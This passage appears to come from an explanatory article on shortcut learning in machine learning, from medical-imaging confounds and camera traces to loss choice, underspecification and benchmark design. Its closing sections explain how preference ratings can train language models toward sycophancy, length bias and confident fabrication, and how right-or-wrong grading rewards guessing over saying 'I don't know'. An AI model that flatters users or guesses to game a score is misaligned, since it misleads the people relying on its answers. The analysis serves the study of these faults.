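| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the label more strongly, the networks did better on the combined test and tended to do worse in Indiana. The number of patients and the overall rate of disease stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut feature.

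A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right. But cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

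The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed.

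Image resolution also affects what a network learns. Zech and colleagues followed the usual practice of shrinking each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, the standard input size for networks pretrained on ImageNet. They warn that this can erase small signs of disease and so make a network rely more on whatever else predicts the label.

### Recorded race in medical images

Images can contain information about an attribute even when no human expert can see it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On three large collections of chest X-rays, a ResNet-34 identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. On collections from hospitals that had not supplied its training images, the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98. Networks also predicted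 race from chest CT scans, mammograms and neck X-rays.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. But the AUC dropped to 0.75 when the training data had the same distribution of diseases in each group. Disease may therefore contribute something, though balancing the groups may also have left fewer images for training.

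Networks could still predict race from degraded images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 by 4. In most cases, networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, some of which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that removing racial information from the inputs might be impossible.

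That conclusion may not apply to every type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and generalised poorly to another institution. The analysis suggests that the networks inferred race from other differences between the patient groups. However, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which are much simpler inputs than images.

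The networks in these experiments were trained with race as the label. A network trained to diagnose disease might not make race as easy to read from its representation. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 to diagnose chest X-rays, froze it and fitted a classifier for race to its representation. The classifier's AUC was only 0.64. The experiments used different samples, and a frozen representation limits what a classifier can use, but the difference from 0.98 is large enough to suggest that a diagnostic network makes race much less prominent than the images would allow.

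Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove racial information by changing the inputs. Blacking out everything except the lungs and their surroundings reduced the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.566 on X-rays from another hospital, but it also reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs reduced the AUC for race less, to 0.593, and left diagnosis almost unchanged at 0.738. Neither method changed the AUC for race much on new images from the original hospital, so cropping is at best a partial remedy.

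Leaving race out of pretraining text has had little effect on differences in error rates between racial groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), the median gap in false-alarm rates between racial groups was 0.092 after pretraining on X-ray reports without demographic terms. It was 0.102 after pretraining on reports that named the patient's race, sex and age band, and 0.093 for a network that started from random weights.

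### Traces of the camera

Ordinary photographs also carry traces that people cannot see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined two kinds. Processing traces come from steps such as JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Acquisition traces reflect the make and model of the camera and settings such as exposure time, aperture and focal length. Linear probes could detect both with accuracy well above chance in networks trained on ImageNet labels.

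Stojnić and colleagues suspected that networks learn these traces because they help predict the label. In LAION's captioned web photographs, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. ImageNet's classes also differ slightly in their JPEG settings. To test the idea, the researchers randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images.

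When p was zero, probes predicted the JPEG setting little better than chance. As p rose, the setting became easier to decode, and so did resizing, camera make and aperture, even though the researchers had not linked these to the classes. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed when the link between JPEG setting and class was weak, but fell substantially when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images, so an in-distribution test would have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

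After ordinary training, probes of successive blocks could read the traces most easily in the middle of the network and less easily after that, which fits the 2015 review's account of layers that suppress irrelevant variation. After training in which the JPEG setting strongly predicted the class, the traces became easier to read all the way to the last block.

To measure whether traces interfere with recognising objects, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by finding the most similar labelled images in the network's representation. They did this once with only the images of the correct class sharing the test image's JPEG setting, and once with only the images of the wrong classes sharing it:

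interference = |accuracy when the correct class shares the setting − accuracy when the wrong classes share it|

A network that ignored compression would score zero. Interference grew with p. The researchers also trained networks on captions, using three sets of 6.4 million LAION images. Interference was higher when subject and camera settings were more strongly linked, and the set with the weakest links led to the best object recognition. In that experiment, however, the probes gave less consistent results than the interference measure.

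Among widely used models, those trained on captions, such as CLIP, and one type trained on labels were the most sensitive to traces. DINOv2, which trains without labels or captions, was among the least sensitive.

A camera trace is a shortcut only if the task is to recognise the subject. Networks with the strongest JPEG links were better at telling AI-generated images from real photographs, where fine pixel patterns are legitimate evidence.

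### Shortcuts in hand-chosen features

Shortcuts can arise even when experts replace raw pixels with a short list of meaningful measurements, as Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) found in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Their field is optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the point at which a function has its lowest value. The best algorithm depends on the function, so researchers compute features from a sample of the function's values and train a model to predict which algorithm will do best.

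Some search algorithms only check which of two points has the lower value. Changing the values of three points from 1, 2 and 9 to 1, 8 and 9 makes no difference to such an algorithm, because the order is the same, but it changes features computed from the values. Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, a common precaution, doesn't remove this difference, since the middle value still moves from 0.125 to 0.875.

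Tanaka and colleagues trained a model on 59 standard features to predict which of two such algorithms would win, then stretched the test functions' values without changing their order. The correct answers stayed the same, but the model's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot affect had an R² of 0.45 on both the original and the stretched functions. Computing all the features from the ranks of the values gave 0.66 on both.

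Adding the value-based features to the rank-based ones lowered the score on stretched functions back to 0.25 or less. The ordinary test would have led designers to include the value-based features, because it ranked the rank-based ones last. Given the experts' long list of features, the model learned to rely on the wrong ones. Many of the value-based features probably helped it recognise which benchmark function it was dealing with, which is no use on a new function.

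### Auditing a dataset before training

In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described G-AUDIT, a method for finding such risks before anyone trains a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) bases G-AUDIT on the two measures used in *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images.

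An attribute's utility is the amount that knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In the samples that Zech and colleagues drew, 5% of patients had pneumonia, so H(Y) was 0.286 bits. If both hospitals have a rate of 5%, the hospital's utility is zero. If the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%, the remaining uncertainty is 0.239 bits and the utility is 0.048 bits, about a sixth of the total. (G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance and for the number of categories.)

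Detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute A from the input. Drenkow and colleagues train a network to predict A, apply it to data it was not trained on, and calculate how much its predictions reveal about the true values. If the disease affects the image and older patients have more cancer, a network could guess age by recognising cancer. The researchers therefore train separate predictors for malignant and benign cases, so that neither can use the diagnosis to infer age.

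An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both measures. The hospital in the balanced samples was easy to detect but had no utility, which fits the similar results inside and outside the training hospitals. For a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign, the audit gave:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
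| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of an image has no medical meaning, but it may indicate which clinic or camera the image came from. The original height was still detectable after the researchers resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible damage, they inserted an artificial mark with a similar utility, trained a classifier and then reversed the mark's association with the label in the test data. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and a real attribute's association with the label rarely reverses completely.

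Low utility does not guarantee equal performance. Skin colour had no utility in this collection, but a model could still do badly on a skin colour that appears in few of the photographs. High scores on both measures don't prove a fault. A real symptom would also score high, so someone with medical knowledge has to interpret the results.

The audit also covers only recorded attributes. The Jerusalem Post quotes Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, as saying that rulers often appear in photographs from cancer clinics and that a model could learn to associate them with cancer. The table has no attribute for the presence of a ruler, so the audit could reveal this problem only indirectly, for instance through image size.

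In records of intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were gaps in the data, such as a missing temperature. Doctors decide which tests to order, so whether a measurement is missing from the input can indicate how ill they thought the patient was.

### Augmentation

Designers can also keep a feature in the input and vary it so that it stops being useful. Augmentation alters training examples, for instance by cropping, blurring or recolouring a photograph, and keeps their labels. For a photograph x with label y, the loss becomes

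loss = average over alterations t of L(f(t(x)), y)

where f is the network and t(x) is the altered photograph. Keeping y the same declares that the alteration makes no difference to the correct answer. The computer has no way to check whether that declaration is true.

Take a network that has to tell sports cars from vans. Shape always matches the label, and 90% of the sports cars but only 10% of the vans are red. If shape and colour are coded as +1 and −1, as breed and pose were in the table of Samoyeds and wolves, the first average push is 0.5 on the shape weight and 0.4 on the colour weight. Now suppose that augmentation switches the colour in a share q of the training pictures. The pushes become

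push on shape = 0.5  and  push on colour = 0.4 × (1 − 2q)

At q = 0.5, the augmentation has removed the colour shortcut. Training no longer pushes the network consistently towards using colour, and shape still gives the right answer every time.

The same augmentation causes errors when two species of flower have the same shape and differ only in colour, one yellow and one purple. Without the augmentation, the push on colour is 0.5 and the network can learn to name every flower correctly. With it, the push is 0.5 × (1 − 2q), which falls to zero at q = 0.5. A yellow picture is then equally likely to have either label, so the network can do no better than give each species a probability of 0.5. More photographs or a larger network would not help, because the augmentation has removed the only information that distinguishes the two species.

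Few real collections of flowers depend this much on colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a standard collection of flower photographs and tested it on greyscale versions. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so shape and pattern must distinguish most of the species. Accuracy fell substantially on most of the medical collections they tested, which included images of blood cells, tissue and skin. Recolouring would be a much riskier augmentation for those collections than for flowers.

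The right augmentation can make networks less dependent on unwanted attributes. In *Drop the shortcuts*, the gaps in chest X-ray models' error rates narrowed after training with augmented images, by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring the training images made a network less sensitive to processing traces but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with greyscale conversion and random colour changes greatly reduced sensitivity to both, and raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. On the optimisation problems, training on stretched functions raised the R² of the value-based features on stretched test functions to at least 0.53 for algorithms that search by order, but in some cases lowered R² on the original functions by up to 0.31.

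### Training without class labels

Self-supervised training derives its targets from the inputs instead of human labels. In one common form, the computer makes two altered versions, or views, of each photograph. It then trains the network to give the two views similar representations and, in many methods, to give different photographs different representations.

The augmentation now determines much of what the network learns and ignores, as class labels did before. Suppose a batch contains a yellow flower and a purple one of the same shape. If the views keep their colours, the network can match two views of the same flower by colour alone, so training strengthens its use of colour. If the augmentation recolours every view at random, colour no longer helps, and the network has to match the views by something else they share. A representation trained this way may make it hard to distinguish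 flowers that differ only in colour, even though nobody gave them the same label. Designers usually choose the augmentation before they know what the network will be used for, so they may not realise that colour will matter.

A network can use anything the augmentation leaves unchanged as a shortcut. Two views of one photograph come from the same camera, so a network can match them partly by their camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues say this is why DINO-family networks are less sensitive to such traces than many others but do not ignore them. DINOv2 trains with the combination of blur, greyscale and colour changes that worked best in the researchers' own tests.

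Other self-supervised tasks make different distinctions important. In rotation prediction, the network has to predict whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Orientation is the label, so training strengthens a feature that ordinary augmentation by rotation would train the network to ignore.

### Texture or shape

A long dispute about whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape has turned largely on these choices. The 2015 review described later layers as detecting parts of familiar objects and then combinations of those parts. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, challenged this account with images in which the two cues disagree. They used a program to give the outline of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed 1,280 of these images to people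 and to four convolutional networks. They counted only answers that matched one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. For the networks it ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

To test whether the networks' design was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. They kept the labels the same, which made texture irrelevant to the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. It correctly classified only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% after normal training. But training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones gave 76.7%, slightly better than normal training.

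They also showed why ordinary ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn whole shapes. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted images after it was trained on them.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) traced part of the bias to random cropping, a routine augmentation. Standard ImageNet training crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges the crop to full size. A small crop of a cat may show fur but no outline, yet it is still labelled "cat". Training on the centre of each picture instead raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the other three networks tested also moved towards shape. However, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6%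 to 70.7%.

Alterations that disturb the surface of an object had the opposite effect to random crops. Hermann and colleagues added them to the training of a ResNet-50 one after another:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
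| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The labels and photographs were the same in every row. In separate experiments, convolutional networks learned to classify images with conflicting shapes and textures at least as easily when the labels gave the shape as when they gave the texture. Self-supervised training and changes to network design had smaller effects than augmentation. Most of the gain on sketches had already come with the colour distortion, when the network still relied more on texture than shape, so a higher shape bias does not by itself guarantee better recognition of drawings.

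In 2025, Burgert and colleagues questioned the cue-conflict test. The "texture" of a conflicting image often includes the second object's colours and recognisable pieces of it, such as clock dials. The texture also covers the background, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. The test also forces a choice, so it shows which cue determines a network's answer when the two conflict, and this may differ from the cue the network needs in ordinary photographs.

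Their alternative was to weaken one cue at a time. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts as well. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and used greyscale to remove colour. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network kept, along with the results for 20 people who saw the same images:

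| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and mainly rely on local shape. The comparison between columns is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the alterations differ in strength. The researchers measured that smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. If smoothing had removed more texture, the standard ResNet-50 might have lost far more than a fifth of its accuracy.

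Comparisons within a column don't have this problem. The standard ResNet-50 lost more than people did when texture was reduced, which supports a milder form of the original finding that networks depend on texture more than people do. The ResNet-50 with modern training has the same design as the standard one but was much more robust to every alteration except the removal of colour, where the difference was small. This supports Hermann and colleagues on the importance of training, although some modern augmentations resemble the shuffling test and may have prepared the network for it.

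A ResNet-50 depended mostly on local shape for everyday photographs, but more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns. Replacing the textures in training images may therefore help a network recognise cats, but would remove much of the evidence it needs to identify farmland.

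## How evaluation metrics select what is learned

To find out whether an alteration such as repainting textures will help, designers usually train one network with it and one without it, and keep the one that scores better. The score is an evaluation metric, a number calculated from a network's outputs on test examples. Test accuracy, the most common metric, plays no direct part in training. It counts correct answers, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged, and training has no gradient to follow. Designers can use it only to choose among networks that already exist, when they tune settings, decide when to stop training or pick a result to publish.

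A metric can also become the training signal. Reinforcement learning makes a language model's high-scoring answers more probable and its low-scoring ones less so, which means the scoring rule directly shapes the model's weights.

### Nine losses on ImageNet

Choosing a loss by its test accuracy can make the representation less useful for other tasks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, using eight networks for each. They tuned each loss and its stopping time by accuracy on about 50,000 held-out training images, as designers normally do. They then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to the last hidden layer for eight other photo datasets.

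The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, is the logarithmic loss extended to many classes. The alternatives change it in various ways. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, dropout randomly switches off units in the last hidden layer during training, and several of the others penalise or fix the size of the weights or scores. The table shows the results for ImageNet and for Stanford Cars, the collection of 196 car models mentioned earlier:

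| Loss | Accuracy on ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen network | Cars, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | **60.3%** | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid (a yes-or-no loss per class) | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Scores of fixed overall size | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 91.2% |
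| Extra penalty on last-layer weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Every alternative to softmax except squared error beat it on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin. A designer who compared only ImageNet accuracy would choose cosine softmax or the sigmoid loss, even though a linear classifier on the frozen cosine-softmax network identified only 36.7% of the cars, compared with 60.3% for ordinary softmax.

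Class separation measures how tightly the network groups images with the same label. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their last-layer representations, and

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two images)

Class separation is 0 if images of one class are as scattered as images in general, and 1 if neural collapse is complete. Two images of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two images from the whole dataset with softmax, and 36% as far apart with cosine softmax. ImageNet puts many different models under "sports car", so a loss that pulls all sports cars together also shrinks the differences that a car classifier needs. Across the losses, higher class separation went with lower average accuracy on the eight other datasets (a rank correlation of −0.93).

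That correlation could have some other cause, since the losses differ in many respects. Kornblith and colleagues therefore kept cosine softmax and varied a single setting. This loss calculates the score of class k as

score = cos(h, wₖ) / τ + bₖ

where h is the last-layer representation, wₖ and bₖ are the class's own weights, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose that the 999 wrong classes all score zero. The correct class then needs a score of 10 to reach a probability of 96%. With τ = 0.01, a cosine of 0.1 is enough, so images of the class can still differ in most directions. With τ = 0.08, the cosine has to be 0.8, so every image of the class must lie within about 37 degrees of the same direction.

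The measurements fit this calculation. At τ = 0.01, class separation was 0.236, and the networks scored 74.9% on ImageNet and 62.9% on cars, which was better on cars than ordinary softmax. At τ = 0.04, they scored 77.6% on ImageNet and 45.1% on cars. At τ = 0.08, ImageNet accuracy was still 77.6%, but accuracy on cars had dropped to 25.7%. A designer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would therefore have had no reason to choose 0.04 over 0.08.

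The damage was mostly confined to the late layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks with different losses and compared their layers by checking whether the same pairs of images produced similar activities in each. The layers were closely alike through most of the network, whatever the loss, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third. In the last hidden layer, 92.8% of the activities were above zero with softmax and fewer than 25% with cosine softmax. The early layers were probably alike because all nine losses were used with the same photographs and labels, which required much the same early features. The losses differ in how they turn the last hidden layer into scores and in what they penalise there.

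This also explains the last column of the table. Fine-tuning changes the late layers considerably, and both softmax and cosine softmax networks reached 91.3% on cars afterward. For most collections, the choice of loss hardly mattered after fine-tuning. An exception was SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, where the fine-tuned cosine networks scored 56.9% and the softmax networks 63.4%. The drop from 60.3% to 36.7% therefore measures what a linear classifier could extract from one layer, and very little of it reflects information missing from the whole network.

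Tight classes help when the new task uses the same classes. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted a new classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories using only 40,000 images, the softmax representation gave the worst result. Slightly more separation than softmax gives helped consistently on only one collection, Oxford-IIIT Pets, where 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes. Not every gain in accuracy has this drawback, because augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy with little change in class separation. The experiments used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Kornblith and colleagues expect that larger datasets with more classes could reduce the conflict, which is consistent with the benefits of fine labels in pretraining.

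### Equal scores, different networks

The cosine networks with τ = 0.04 and τ = 0.08 had the same ImageNet accuracy but different representations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem, calling a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on an in-distribution test. The stars and moons were an extreme case, since even a perfect score did not show whether the network used location or shape. If designers check only the test score, the model they get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples.

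D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the wrong model scores highest on the test. As an example of such a case, they give a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The doctor may have had information that the photograph lacks, so the marks improve predictions even for a network that already makes the best use of the lesion's appearance. The network with the highest test score must therefore use the ink, and selection by test accuracy will tend to pick it. Removing its reliance on the ink lowers its test accuracy. Under underspecification, a network that uses the intended features is among the top scorers, so a designer who could recognise it could choose it without losing test accuracy.

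D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only details such as the seed, and gave the copies stress tests to separate faults in the data from differences caused by the seed. Suppose ten copies all score between 94.8% and 95.2% on the ordinary test. If all ten score about 70% on a stress test, the fault probably lies in the data. If they range from 60% to 85%, the data allowed several solutions and the seed determined which one each copy learned.

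They used three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test reports accuracy separately for subgroups of the ordinary test set, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, for instance because of added noise or a different camera.
- A contrastive test changes one example at a time and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

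D'Amour and colleagues found signs of underspecification in all the fields they examined: image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The models they tested were of the quality that companies use in products, so the finding isn't limited to toy problems. Two networks that respond differently to a stress test must compute different things, but the test measures only outputs, so it can't show whether one network lacks a feature or merely gives it less weight.

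Training and comparing a few copies of an image classifier takes fairly little compute. A developer who can train a large model only once cannot measure how much its behavior varies between runs, and a good score from that run is weak evidence of how a second one would have behaved.

### What an average hides

The stratified test matters because an average can stay high while a small group does badly. Take a collection of wolves and Samoyeds in which one photograph in twenty shows an animal against the other's usual background. A network that is right on 97.9% of the usual photographs and 40% of the unusual ones has an average accuracy of

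0.95 × 97.9% + 0.05 × 40% = 95%

The first network is less accurate than a coin flip on the unusual photographs. Suppose that a second network is right on 94.5% of the usual photographs and 85% of the unusual ones. Its average is 94%, slightly lower than the first network's, so a designer who selects by average accuracy discards it. Because few of the photographs are unusual, the 45-point improvement on them adds only 2.25 points to the average, and a loss of 2.4 points on the usual photographs is enough to cancel it.

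Researchers commonly report worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, which is a network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. By this metric the first network scores 40% and the second 85%, so the designer keeps the second.

Selecting by the minimum requires group labels, at least in the data used for selection, and it does not help with hidden stratification, where nobody has identified the subclass. Small groups also make the metric noisy. If a test set of 1,000 photographs contains only 50 unusual ones, an accuracy of 40% on them has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 0.7 points for an average accuracy of 95% on the whole set. If a designer tries twenty networks that each have a true accuracy of 40% on unusual photographs, and their errors are independent, at least one will probably score 50% or more by chance. The designer needs new unusual photographs to measure the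 true accuracy of the highest-scoring network.

The metric also influences when training stops. Networks tend to learn common features first, so average accuracy may level off once a network can classify typical photographs. Stopping then saves computing time but leaves rarer features underdeveloped. Kornblith and colleagues also observed that, with softmax, class separation peaked early in training and then fell, while with the other losses it levelled off or continued to rise. Stopping the same training run at different times may therefore produce networks with similar accuracy that differ in how well they separate subclasses.

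### Questions that need no picture

A model can also score highly by using a part of the input that the designers did not mean to test. For example, the hypothesis-only classifier labelled 67% of SNLI correctly. Tests that ask models questions about pictures have the same weakness, because many of the questions, such as what colour a banana is, have a likely answer whatever the picture shows.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about pictures, with four options each. General knowledge is enough to answer 600 of them, and the other 400 require the picture. A model that ignores the pictures but has excellent general knowledge gets all 600 right and a quarter of the rest by guessing, so it scores 70%. A second model uses the pictures, but it can answer only half of the questions of each kind and guesses on the others, so it scores 62.5%. The model that never uses a picture ranks first, and a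 developer who tunes by this score will improve general knowledge before anything visual.

When the test is rerun without the pictures, the first model still scores 70%, but the second drops to 47.5% because it can now only guess on the 400 visual questions. The gain from seeing the pictures, zero for the first model and 15 points for the second, measures visual skill better than either total score.

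A model that scores well without pictures may still use them when they are available and reach the same answers it would have guessed without them. A researcher could report scores on the questions that need the picture separately, as with the two SNLI test sets.

### Ratings as a training signal

Answers to open-ended requests have no single correct label, so developers of language models often turn to preference ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number r that predicts these choices:

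probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. For a feature that enters r as a weighted sum, the push on its weight is

(1 − p) × (its value in the chosen answer − its value in the rejected answer)

where p is that probability. This is the error from the earlier yes-or-no classifier, applied to a difference between two answers. Any feature that is more common in chosen answers gains weight, whether or not the rater was thinking about it. In the terms used for medical costs, quality is the target construct and the rating is a proxy label.

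Length is a simple case. Suppose that raters who compare two equally correct answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best if it gives the longer answer an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement to produce answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution is

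new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to produce either of two answers before training, and raters prefer the longer one 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, full training makes the longer answer 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the shorter one, so the model produces it over the shorter one 98% of the time. Real training may stop well before this point, but the formula shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

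The same calculation applies if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with an opinion the user has stated. A model trained on their ratings would learn to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Testing the reward model on new comparisons would not expose the problem, because the new raters would have the same bias and a reward model that predicted it would score higher.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward model favours long and confident answers over accurate ones, training shifts the language model towards detailed fabrications. The argument doesn't establish the size of this effect, which depends on how strongly raters prefer such answers and how hard developers train. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that preference ratings have also reduced some hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods,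 including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

For questions with a known answer, developers can grade responses automatically instead of using raters, giving one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Most public benchmarks use this rule to compare finished models, and reinforcement learning can use it as the reward.

Suppose a model's best guess at a question has a probability p of being correct. "I don't know" scores 0, and the guess scores p on average. If the model guesses with probability q and otherwise abstains, its average score is

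average score = q × p

Guessing more often raises the expected score as long as a guess has some chance of being right, so reinforcement keeps making guesses more likely. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which gives it a higher expected score than not answering. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

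Right-or-wrong grading can also rank a model that guesses above one that answers "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right. The second scores 70 to the first's 60, despite giving 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its criteria may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

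Their remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. Answering therefore pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold:

| Chance that the answer is right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
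|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

With a threshold of t = 0.5, the model that abstains still scores 60 points, and the model that guesses drops from 70 to 40. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.

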